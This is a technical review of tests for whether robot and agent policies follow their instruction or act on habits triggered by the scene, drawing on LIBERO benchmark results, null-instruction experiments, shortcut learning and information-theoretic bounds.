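# Testing whether an agent follows its instruction or the habits its surroundings trigger

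## Agents, instructions and scenes that predict the task

Robots, web agents and language models can complete a task without using their instruction when their surroundings already indicate which task is coming. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm that received the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" and carried it out. The researchers then replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, such as "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm moved along nearly the same path, grasped the salad dressing and tried to place it in the basket.

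The robot's score on the original task does not reveal this. Evaluators usually report a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot reaches the goal. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) describes a typical procedure for LIBERO, the simulation benchmark that the salad dressing example comes from. The robot attempts each task 50 times, and a program checks whether the goal condition holds, for instance whether the bottle is in the basket. A trial that runs out of time counts as a failure.

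Zhou and colleagues point out that a LIBERO test task keeps the instruction, objects, surroundings and success condition of the matching training task. Only the objects' starting positions change, and only slightly. One robot might look for whatever object the instruction names, while another fetches the salad dressing whenever it sees a particular set of groceries. Every test trial with those groceries comes with the salad dressing instruction, so both robots would succeed equally often, and a success rate above 95% could come from either.

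### Policies and how they learn

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes and is told into actions. Researchers write it as π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of an action a given an observation o and an instruction ℓ. The scene is everything the agent observes apart from the instruction. In Hugging Face's *LIBERO* documentation, the policy receives two camera images, one of the workspace and one from the robot's wrist, and eight numbers for the position of the arm and gripper. It returns seven numbers, six to move and rotate the gripper and one to open or close it.

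Most policies in this field learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while the system records the observations and the movements. Training then adjusts the policy until its output at each recorded moment is close to what the person did. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 50 such demonstrations for every task, which human experts recorded with a hand-held 3D controller.

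This kind of training penalises wrong movements. It does not penalise a policy for arriving at the right movements by the wrong route. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, set out what a policy can learn when it has no instruction at all. In slightly simplified notation, with k standing for the possible tasks:

p(a | o) = Σₖ p(k | o) · p(a | o, k)

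A policy that ignores the instruction mixes the movements that suit each task, weighting each task k by p(k | o), its probability given the observed scene o. If ten tasks occur equally often in a scene, p(k | o) is one tenth for each, and the policy has to guess. If only one task ever occurs there, p(k | o) is 1 for that task, and the mixture contains only its movements. The instruction then adds nothing to the prediction, so a policy that ignores it fits the demonstrations as well as one that uses it.

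Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further on robot demonstrations so that it produces movements. They hope the model keeps its knowledge of objects and words, and so can follow instructions that no robot dataset covers. Two VLAs recur in the evidence, OpenVLA (7 billion parameters) and π0.5 (3.3 billion). In the scores that Chen and colleagues collected, π0.5 succeeds on 96.9% of LIBERO trials and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved training recipe, on 97.1%. Their own policy reaches 97.0% with 49 million parameters and no pretrained vision-language model, so the standard LIBERO score barely reflects any knowledge of language the larger models have.

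### Shortcut learning

The salad dressing case is one of a wider class of failures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. A well-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grassland but not at the beach, because it relies on grass to identify them.

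They isolated the mechanism in a toy experiment, training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule, and no test on similar data could have shown which rule the network had learned, since both give the same answers there.

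For a robot, the arrangement of objects corresponds to position in those pictures, and the instruction corresponds to shape. A scene habit is a shortcut of this kind, in which features of the scene that went together with a task in training, such as groceries on a table, trigger the behaviour regardless of the instruction. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), the identity of a task can become entangled with particular robot bodies, camera set-ups and movement paths as well as with scenes. More data reduces the problem only if it adds the missing variation, so a thousand more demonstrations of salad dressing among the same groceries would leave the shortcut intact.

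Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a model learns. This matters for the robot evidence because a model may not learn a shortcut that is available in its data. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, added to every training image a coloured square that identified the task, but the resulting policy did not come to rely on it. They attribute this to the pretrained language pathway, which already fitted the data. Inspecting a dataset can therefore show where a scene habit might form, but finding out whether it did requires testing the trained policy.

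### LIBERO and its four suites

Most of the robot evidence comes from the LIBERO benchmark, so its design determines much of what the tests can show. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should carry knowledge from earlier tasks to later ones. They did not set out to measure whether a robot reads its instruction. To separate knowledge of places, objects and goals, they made a suite of ten tasks for each and kept the other two as constant as they could. Another 100 tasks mix all three, and the ten longest form a fourth suite, LIBERO-Long.

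The suites differ sharply in how far the scene identifies the task. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, extracted the structure from the files that define the tasks. The table combines their counts with Xie and Alanwar's account of the layouts. Its second column counts sets of furniture and objects, so two tasks that share a set can still start from different arrangements.

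| Suite | Sets of furniture and objects | Tasks | What changes from task to task | Does the starting scene identify the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 10 | The goal | No |
| Spatial | 1 | 10 | The starting place of the target bowl | Yes, through the arrangement |
| Object | 10 | 10 | The target and the objects around it | Yes |
| Long | 9 | 10 | Usually both the objects and the goal | Yes for eight tasks, no for two |

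In the Goal suite, the robot always faces the same objects, including a cabinet, stove, plate, bowl and wine bottle. It may have to turn on the stove, put the bowl on the plate or open the middle drawer. All ten tasks are possible from the same start, and only the instruction identifies the right one, so a weakness in handling language shows up as a wrong choice of task. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) reports that its policy often completed the wrong task on this suite when the policy's language component was kept fixed during training.

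The Object suite, which includes the salad dressing task, is close to the opposite case. *From Noise to Intent* (2026) lists its ten instructions, which are all to pick up an item, such as the milk, the ketchup or the butter, and place it in the basket. The meaning of the instruction identifies the object, as Trinh and colleagues describe, but so does the layout, because each target has its own set of objects around it. A policy can therefore learn to fetch the item that was always the target among those objects.

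In the Spatial suite, every task is to put a black bowl on a plate. The table holds two identical bowls, and the instruction identifies the target by its location, such as "next to the cookie box" or "on the stove". Each of the ten tasks has its own starting arrangement, so a policy that has seen the demonstrations can pick the right bowl without the instruction, although a person who had not seen them could not. *AxisGuide* (2026) maps these tasks and marks a typical region for the target bowl in each. The cue is subtler than in the Object suite because the same objects appear every time and only their placement differs.

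Most tasks in the Long suite have two steps, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it. Eight of the suite's nine settings have only one task each. In the ninth, a living room, the robot must put either the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce or the cream cheese and the butter in the basket.

For a rough calculation from these counts, suppose a policy has perfect motor skills and recognises every arrangement, but ignores the instruction and always does the same task in a given arrangement. It could score 100% on both Object and Spatial. It would score 90% on Long, where it would fail one of the two tasks that share a living room, and 10% on Goal, so its average over the four suites would be 75%. Policies that average around 97% must therefore be using the instruction in the Goal suite, but their equally high scores on the other three suites are almost no evidence of whether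 they use it there.

Even on Goal, a high score doesn't show how a policy uses the instruction. The policy could treat the ten fixed sentences as labels, without connecting the word "stove" to the stove. In the original LIBERO experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with labels such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well the robot learned. They attributed this to the encoded descriptions serving only to tell the tasks apart. However, they ran this comparison on the Long suite, where the scene nearly always identifies the task, so the policy may have had little use for either the descriptions or the labels.

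Chen and colleagues find that, as in LIBERO, each scene identifies its task in RoboTwin 2.0, another common simulation benchmark, which has 50 tasks for robots with two arms. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its block-handling tasks in *ManipScope* and found that each has a single fixed goal, which the various instructions paraphrase, so a policy never has to use the instruction to choose between objects during training.

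### Three ways to test for a scene habit

To fix this, evaluators use three kinds of instruction to break the link between scene and instruction, as Geirhos and colleagues did with position and shape. A test scene's designated task is the task they originally built it for.

- A null instruction is empty, meaningless or without content, and an agent that depends on its instruction should stop completing the designated task more often than chance would allow.
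- A counterfactual instruction asks for a different task that is possible in the unchanged scene, and the agent should switch to that task.
- A contradictory instruction conflicts with itself or with the scene, or asks for something impossible there, and the agent should stop, object or ask instead of carrying out the designated task.

The string of random letters in the salad dressing case was a null instruction. A counterfactual instruction would name another item on the same table, and a contradictory one might name an item that is not in view. An agent with a strong scene habit would reach for the salad dressing under all three instructions.

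### Scenes for web agents and language models

A web agent is a program that operates websites for a user by clicking, typing and scrolling. Its scene is the page, which it may observe as a screenshot, the underlying code or both. If nearly every training task on airline websites ended in a booking, an agent with a scene habit might fill in a flight search form and proceed to payment even though the user had asked only about the baggage allowance. All text on the page is part of the scene, even text worded as a command, because it does not come from the user.

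For a language model, the scene is the text around the instruction and the format of that text, such as a document, a few worked examples or a list of answer options. When a question is followed by four lettered options, the task is usually to give the letter of the correct one. A model with a scene habit might give that letter even when the instruction is to pick the worst-worded option.

The same three tests apply to robots and language models, but the instruction is harder to separate from the scene for a language model. A robot's policy receives the instruction and camera images as separate inputs, so an experimenter can change the instruction without changing the images. A language model receives both as one text. The experimenter has to decide which words count as the instruction, and changing them can also change the length, layout or familiarity of the whole prompt.

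## What it means for behaviour to depend on an instruction

An agent's behaviour depends on its instruction if changing only the instruction changes what the agent does. To check this for the robot with the groceries, an experimenter would put every object back in the same place, replace "salad dressing" with "ketchup" in the instruction and run the robot again. In policy notation, the experimenter is testing whether π(a | o, ℓ) differs from π(a | o, ℓ′), where ℓ and ℓ′ are the two instructions and o is the unchanged scene. Many policies produce slightly different movements on every run, so the experimenter has to repeat both conditions and look for a difference larger than that variation.

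Behaviour depends on an instruction only if the instruction is a cause of it. A robot may fetch the salad dressing every time someone tells it to, but for some reason other than the words. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, write P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y when someone sets X to the value x. This can differ from the distribution of Y when X is merely observed to be x, if X and Y share a common cause. In robot benchmarks, the task the designers choose is such a cause, because it determines both the instruction and the objects on the table. The instruction and the movement are therefore correlated even in a robot that responds only to the objects.

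An instruction can also affect one part of an agent's behaviour and not another. *InstructMove* (2026) kept 100 scenes fixed and varied only the instruction. This influenced what the VLA π0.5 reached for more than whether it reached. The model could find a new object when the instruction described one, but it often grasped something even when the instruction gave it no valid target.

### Three claims about following an instruction

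Someone who says that a robot follows its instruction may be making any of three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

- The action changes when the instruction changes.
- The action changes to what the new instruction asks for.
- The action changes in this way because the agent related the words to the scene in front of it.

Suppose the new instruction is to fetch the ketchup. A robot that slows down but fetches the salad dressing anyway has reacted to the words without obeying them. A robot that fetches the ketchup has obeyed, but it may only have learned to move to a certain spot on the table whenever it receives the word "ketchup". If so, it will pick up the milk when someone swaps the ketchup and the milk.

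A policy can react to its instruction without following it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies on LIBERO's Object suite. When they replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the designated task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the wording affected its behaviour. But when they asked for a different object in view, π0.5 went for the original object on 86.5% of trials and for the requested one on 13.0%. The other three policies went for the requested object on less than 2% of trials. Simple classifiers could still identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity, so the information was present but rarely determined the choice.

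Following instructions in familiar layouts is also weak evidence that a policy relates words to the scene. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which each training scene allows several tasks, so a policy needs the instruction to do well. On tasks about spatial relations, such as picking the object to the left of another, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) scored 98.2% for choosing the right target. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction, the score fell to 0. The policy had used the words, but apparently as a label for a place or movement it knew from training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) notes that strengthening the influence of language on a policy does not necessarily help the arm reach the target's current position.

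Instruction dependence is best defined as the extent to which changing only the instruction shifts the agent's behaviour towards what the new instruction specifies. It is not enough for the agent to merely react to different wording. Testing whether the agent related the words to the scene requires changing the scene as well.

### What ordinary data can show

Ordinary data, in which scenes and instructions go together as they did in training, cannot settle any of this. Information theory makes the limit exact. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | o) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer remains about the instruction after seeing the scene. It is 0 if the scene identifies the instruction, 1 if the scene leaves two equally likely instructions, and about 3.32 if it leaves ten. The conditional mutual information I(ℓ; a | o) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once the observer also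 sees the action:

I(ℓ; a | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | a, o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The inequality holds because H(ℓ | a, o), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene and the action, cannot be negative. Seeing the action can therefore reduce uncertainty about the instruction by at most the amount that remained after seeing the scene alone.

The same quantity measures how much the instruction helps predict the action when the scene is known. It therefore limits how much a policy can improve its predictions in training by using language.

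As an example, suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in a single kitchen. In 95% of them the instruction is "open the drawer", and in 5% it is "turn on the stove". Then:

H(ℓ | o) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

An agent that ignores its instructions and always opens the drawer scores 95% on a test with the same mix of requests. An agent that follows every instruction correctly scores 100%, and a few failed grasps could hide that five-point difference. An agent that ignores its instructions might instead choose at random in the proportions it saw in training, and score 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. If the test asks for the drawer and the stove equally often, the entropy rises to 1 bit and both agents that ignore instructions drop to 50%, while the one that follows them stays at 100%.

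Guo and colleagues calculated this entropy for LIBERO. They counted tasks instead of exact sentences, because ten paraphrases of one request would raise H(ℓ | o) without giving the robot more tasks to choose between. The four suites together have 0.88 bits. The ten Goal tasks share a scene and contribute 10/40 × log₂ 10, or about 0.83 bits. Two Long tasks share a living room and contribute 2/40 × log₂ 2, or 0.05 bits. The other 28 tasks contribute nothing because each has its own scene. By the same calculation, RoboFollow has 3.78 bits.

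These figures describe only the starting scene. *APT* (2026) points out that a demonstration contains many images but only one instruction. Once the gripper is closing on the stove's knob, a policy can identify the task from the image alone, so even in the Goal suite it needs the instruction mainly at the beginning.

### Models trained with no language at all

One way to find out how much a dataset requires language is to train a policy without any. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LangForce* by hiding the instruction from a VLA, so that it learned from images alone. On 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot in the RoboCasa simulation benchmark, this policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. With 50 trials per task, chance could produce a gap of that size. But both policies failed more than half the time, so difficulty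 with the movements could have hidden some benefit from language.

Their LIBERO results are easier to interpret. They trained on all four suites together and tested on each. For each suite, the table lists their success rate, the entropy, and the best score, calculated earlier, that a policy can get while ignoring its instruction.

| Suite | Entropy of the task, given the scene | Best score without language | Trained without language | Trained with language |
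|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0 bits | 100% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 0 bits | 100% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 0.2 bits | 90% | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 3.32 bits | 10% | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The policy without language comes close to the best possible score on three suites. It falls about ten points short on Spatial, perhaps because the cue there is subtler. On the Object suite, it does slightly better than the policy with language.

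Lian and colleagues also trained models with and without language on two large collections of real robot demonstrations. The training error was 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it, which they regard as comparable. They then tested the models in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training images. The model without language succeeded on almost no trials, and they treat this as the key evidence for a visual shortcut. But their standard model, trained with language, succeeded on 55.2% of trials. If ordinary training had taught that model to ignore its instruction, the two should have failed about equally often. The comparison suggests that the standard model learned something from language that the images alone did not provide.

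A model that has never received an instruction can show what the data and the benchmark require, but neither it nor the bound can show whether a policy trained with language uses that language.

### From the data to the trained policy

Lian and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the bound. They correctly write that the mutual information is "forced to vanish" in datasets where the scene determines the instruction, but they are wrong to infer that this in theory prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already captures.

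If every demonstration in a kitchen is "open the drawer", H(ℓ | o) is 0, so I(ℓ; a | o) is also 0, whatever kind of agent is acting. An agent that would turn on the stove if asked produces the same data as one that ignores language. Janzing and colleagues state more generally that if X is a copy of Z, the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z must be zero, even when X strongly influences Y. They also note that observational data cannot reveal the effect of combinations of inputs that never occur. "Turn on the stove" in this kitchen is such a combination. The trained policy will still do something when given that instruction, but what it does will depend on its earlier training, its architecture and the cues it happened to learn first.

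An experimenter can remove the problem by choosing the instruction at random in the same scene. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes such a measure, information flow, which Ay and Polani proposed in 2008. It is the mutual information under intervention instead of passive observation. If the experimenter asks for the drawer and the stove equally often, the information flow is 1 bit for the obedient agent in the kitchen and 0 for the deaf one.

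Policies trained on equally redundant data differ in how much they depend on their instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave three policies an empty instruction on the Object suite. The success rate was 96.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 31.6% for π0.5, and 0% for SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA. All three had trained on LIBERO, so the data alone cannot explain these differences.

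*Language2Drive* (2026) applies the redundancy argument to driving models, where the view of the road, the car's own motion and the planned route often predict the manoeuvre without the instruction. It suggests this redundancy as a plausible explanation for weak instruction following, but says that only instruction ablations and controlled training comparisons can establish how much of the behaviour the redundancy explains.

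### When the scene and the instruction are both sufficient

Xie and Alanwar ran such a comparison with their coloured squares. They fine-tuned two copies of OpenVLA on the same 428 demonstrations from the Goal suite. For one copy, they painted a square in the corner of every image from the workspace camera, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. For the other, they left the images without squares. Adding the square lowered H(ℓ | o) from 3.32 bits to 0.

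The policy trained with squares followed the instruction even when the square's colour indicated a different task, which suggests that redundancy alone does not make a policy ignore language. The researchers started each trial with the layout and square of one task but gave the instruction for another. Over 450 such trials, the policy carried out the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the control policy, which had never seen a square. When they replaced the instruction with gibberish or nothing, the policy completed the task the square indicated on 7 to 8% of trials, compared with 3 to 6% for the control. Removing the square, or changing it to match the instruction, altered the results by no more than five percentage points.

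This is a counterexample to the claim that redundant data force a policy to ignore language. Xie and Alanwar say the pretrained language pathway had a head start, which left little error for the square to correct. On their account, redundancy permits a shortcut, and the policy learns whichever cue reduces the error first. They suggest that the policy learns the layout in the Object suite for the same reason, because the model's vision system already represents it well.

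Earlier work on neural networks supports this idea. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily each could be read from the networks before training. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved that when a simplified type of network trains on several kinds of input together, the inputs compete and the network learns to use only some of them.

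The coloured-square result comes from a single comparison, with one model and one artificial cue. The square covered about 1.6% of one of the two camera images, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters for about 15,000 steps. A larger cue or longer training might have changed the result. Xie and Alanwar also did not repeat the training with a model that had not yet learned to connect instructions with movements, which would be the most direct test of their explanation.

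A pretrained policy can also learn to follow a visual cue instead of its instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations from a real robot arm with two cameras. The first camera angle always appeared with one object and its instruction, and the second with another object and instruction. When they gave the second instruction while using the first camera angle, the robot tended to carry out the first instruction. It succeeded on only 20% of such mismatched trials. Like OpenVLA, π0 had already trained on large amounts of robot data with instructions, so that training does not always prevent the problem.

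The results may differ because a new camera angle changes almost the whole image, while the square changed one corner. Xing and colleagues suggest that training favours the cue that differs more between parts of the dataset, and in robot data the images usually differ more than the instructions do. In their simulations, policies relied less on the camera angle when the two sets of angles were closer together, which fits this suggestion. Whether a cue has a head start may therefore depend on how conspicuous it is as well as on what the model learned earlier, and no one can yet predict from a dataset which cue a given policy will use.

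### Changing the objective or the data

If a redundant instruction can still influence a policy, developers may be able to strengthen that influence without collecting new demonstrations. LangForce attempts this by changing the training objective. The model processes each example once with the images alone and once with the images and the instruction. An added term rewards internal representations of the action that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the images alone. With the same demonstrations, this raised the success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.

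That gain could come partly from better recognition or movement, since SimplerEnv measures success, not how the model responds to a changed instruction. A test with real vegetables is more informative, because Lian and colleagues recorded the demonstrations for all four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce succeeded on 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the standard model. But when Guo and colleagues tried LangForce on RoboFollow, it did not close the gap between familiar scenes and scenes with changed layouts or newly combined instructions.

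Lian and colleagues regard more ambiguous demonstrations as the fundamental solution, and experiments that change the data support this view. Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both camera angles, so that the angle no longer identified the task. The policy stopped following the camera angle, and success on mismatched trials rose from 20% to 75%.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, made this kind of change to existing datasets without recording anything new. They gave a vision-language model images from a demonstration and asked it what else the robot could have done. Where the robot had turned right towards a hallway, for example, the model might propose turning left to a door. The model then translated each proposal into a simple command such as "turn left". A second policy, trained on such commands, generated the matching movement. The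 same image then appeared in the training data with several instructions and a different action for each.

They motivate the method with the same mutual information, but they assume, and then test, that this quantity is linked to a policy's behaviour. On 27 navigation tasks in three real environments, a policy trained on the expanded data did 27% better than an otherwise identical policy trained without the additions. In tests with a robot arm and several objects on the table, it succeeded about twice as often. Performance improved even though human judges rated only about 70% of the added labels as correct.

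The expanded datasets were also larger, so part of the benefit could come from having more data. But more data should have helped in simple scenes too, and the two robot-arm policies performed about equally well when the table had no distracting objects and the scene already identified the task.

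## Taking the instruction away

A null test runs a trained agent in its usual scene with an instruction that specifies no task, such as an empty string. If the agent still does the original task, it did not need the instruction to do it in that scene.

Evaluators use other null instructions too. Nonsense such as "xxx" tests whether the policy reacts to the presence of any text. "Do something" is a real request that leaves the task open, and "the sky is blue" is a fluent sentence that contains no request. Grant and colleagues also used a filler made of function words, with exactly as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads) as the real instruction, so that everything else in the input kept its position. Comparing these variants helps separate the effect of missing meaning from that of missing text.

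### Removing language and training without it

A null test shows what a policy does when an input it has always had is missing. Lian and colleagues instead trained a policy without language, so its score shows how much the scenes reveal about the task. The results of the two methods can be very different. On LIBERO's Object suite, the model trained without language almost always succeeded, while SmolVLA, which was trained with language, never succeeded when its instruction was empty.

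Training on part of the input has a longer history. In natural language inference, a system receives a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, false or neither, which should not be possible from the hypothesis alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on hypotheses alone, and on six of ten datasets it did better than always giving the most common answer. On SNLI, the largest of the ten, it scored 69.0%, against 34.3% for the most common answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% on SNLI with a simpler classifier and traced the clues to the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Hypotheses with words such as "nobody" and "no" were often false. Models that received both sentences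 also did better where these clues were present. One scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest.

Researchers also applied the idea to tasks that combine language and images. Gururangan and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Cirik and colleagues, in which models that received no text still did well at finding the object a phrase described. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason and colleagues, 2018) examined how well models did at visual navigation and question answering when given only one kind of input. In visual navigation, an agent typically follows written directions through a building. An agent that reaches its destination without the directions resembles the robot that fetches the salad dressing without being asked.

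If a model succeeds with only part of the input, the data contain a cue. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes, this does not show that models with the full input use the cue. Nor does failure with partial input show that the data are free of cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), showed that data can contain simple patterns that are visible only in the full input. In one set of their examples, the hypothesis that a boy is crying is sometimes true and sometimes false, so a model can't predict the answer from the hypothesis alone. But where the hypothesis is false, the premise mentions a camera. A model that receives both sentences could learn to rely on the word "camera" without comparing their meanings.

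A policy trained on images alone scores only about 10% on LIBERO's Goal suite, but a policy trained with language could still be using the ten instructions just as labels to tell the tasks apart.

### Scores without an instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a null test on three VLAs already trained on LIBERO, removing the language input on the original tasks. They did this before turning to their main contribution, LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives new instructions in LIBERO's scenes. The table shows the success rates without language input, with the average for normal instructions in the last column.

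| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average without instruction | Average with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 97.1% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% | 96.9% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 94.2% |

When its instruction is missing, OpenVLA-OFT's average score is not far below 75%, the most that a policy can score on the four suites while ignoring instructions. Its scores also resemble those of the model that Lian and colleagues trained without language, differing by less than two percentage points on Object, Goal and Long, and by seven on Spatial.

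π0 is very different, although its score with normal instructions is only slightly lower. It succeeds on about a quarter of Object trials without an instruction, even though the scene identifies the task. It may need the words to choose a target, or the missing input may disrupt its behaviour in some other way. The success rate does not separate these explanations.

Grant and colleagues found a similar contrast between suites in other VLAs. With an empty instruction, X-VLA succeeded on 60% of Object trials and 10% of Goal trials, and GR00T N1.5 succeeded on 70% of Object trials and 0% of Goal trials. They conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene leaves the task unclear. But the suites' design explains part of this contrast, because a policy that ignores its instruction can score 100% on Object but only 10% on Goal.

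The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded on 56.6% of Object trials in Fang and colleagues' experiment but on 31.6% in Grant and colleagues', which started all 50 trials of each task from a single fixed arrangement. Software can also affect the score, because some programs replace an empty string with a default sentence before the policy receives it.

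### What a low score on the Goal suite hides

Without an instruction, π0.5 still does a good deal, even though it scores only about 10% on Goal. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, show this in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They recorded what the robot did whenever it failed to do the designated task.

The researchers tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five model families. All the trials took place in the Goal suite's kitchen, where every task is possible from every start. They took 20 starting arrangements from each of the ten tasks, for 200 in total. They used the same starts and random seeds for every instruction, so they could compare what a policy did with and without an instruction from the same position.

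After every step, a program checked the goals of all ten tasks. Each trial lasted at most 300 steps and fell into one of four categories:

- **Completion:** the robot achieved the goal of some task in the scene, whether or not it was the designated one.
- **Attempt:** the robot completed nothing, but its gripper touched an object or a fixture such as the stove.
- **Non-contact motion:** the robot completed and touched nothing, but its gripper moved at least 5 cm.
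- **Non-start:** the robot completed and touched nothing, and its gripper stayed within 5 cm of its starting position.

An ordinary success rate counts only completions of the designated task, so a robot that stays still and a robot that puts the wrong object on the stove both count as failures. Jang and colleagues therefore also report any-task completion, the share of trials in which the robot completes any of the ten tasks. The last three columns below show their results with an empty instruction.

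| Checkpoint | Designated task, normal instruction | Designated task, empty instruction | Any task, empty instruction | Most common completed task, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 9.0% | 94.0% | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 92.5% | 6.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on the rack |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 5.0% | 56.5% | Bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 96.0% | 3.0% | 43.5% | Bowl on top of the cabinet |
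| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 2.5% | 30.5% | Bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | Turn on the stove |

π0.5 completed the designated task in only 9.0% of trials, but it completed some task in 94.0%. It was almost as active without an instruction as with one.

For the first five checkpoints, the designated-task score is roughly a tenth of the any-task score. Each of the ten tasks is the designated one in a tenth of the trials, so this is the ratio one would expect if the robot's choice had nothing to do with the designated task. A robot that always completed the same task would score exactly 10%, the score Fang and colleagues measured for OpenVLA-OFT. According to Jang and colleagues, Xie and Alanwar had already observed such behaviour in that model, which turned on the stove or put the bowl on it when given gibberish or no instruction.

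Jang and colleagues ran each of the six checkpoints 200 times with an empty instruction, 200 times with "do something" and 200 times with "xxx". The agent started moving in all 3,600 trials.

Unlike the other models, SmolVLA rarely completed a task when the instruction was empty. It did so in only five of 200 trials, although the stove was the first thing it touched in 198. When told to "do something", it touched nothing in 153 trials, but its arm moved at least 5 cm in all of those, with a median largest displacement of 42 cm. SmolVLA also had the lowest success rate with normal instructions, so Jang and colleagues cannot tell whether it fails to select a task without language or is just worse at completing tasks. Its consistent movement towards the stove suggests that it at least has a preferred target.

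### Default tasks

A default task is what an agent does in a scene when the instruction doesn't indicate what to do. In the Goal kitchen, the default varies between checkpoints even though the scene is the same. For example, the two versions of GR00T N1.7 have different defaults, and so do π0.5 and SmolVLA. Jang and colleagues conclude that the default depends on the checkpoint and its training.

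π0.5, Evo-1 and Fast-WAM may all default to putting the bowl on the plate because of how often that task appears in their training data. As far as their developers document it, all three were trained on the four LIBERO suites together. Every task in the Spatial suite is to put a black bowl on a plate, which makes this by far the most common kind of task in the combined data. The two GR00T checkpoints, which have other defaults, finished their training on the Goal suite alone, where this is only one task in ten. No one has tested this explanation, which would require changing how often a task appears in training and checking whether the default changes.

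The wording of the null instruction has little effect on the default. Of the five checkpoints that often complete a task, four each have the same most common task whether the instruction is an empty string, "do something" or "xxx". The fifth, Evo-1, put the bowl on the stove 42 times and on the plate 41 times when told to "do something".

A default is a tendency, not a fixed response. When Jang and colleagues repeated trials of the GR00T checkpoints with a different random seed, the same start led to the same outcome only 47–65% of the time. Overall completion rates varied much less, so a null test needs many trials and more than one seed.

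In scenes with only one training task, an agent given no instruction usually attempts that task. Fang and colleagues recorded where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials in scenes based on the Spatial suite. When it had no instruction, its grasps still centred mainly on the object from the scene's training task.

### Trying to make the robot wait

These policies never wait because the demonstrations they learn from include no example in which the right response is to do nothing. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot is stationary.

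Jang and colleagues first tried telling the robots to wait. They began each prompt with "if no task is given do not move", and used this sentence alone when the instruction was empty. The sentence never produced a non-start in any of the six checkpoints. In the official GR00T, Fast-WAM and Evo-1, any-task completion rose. The policies seem to have treated the sentence as part of a task description, since it often changed which task they did.

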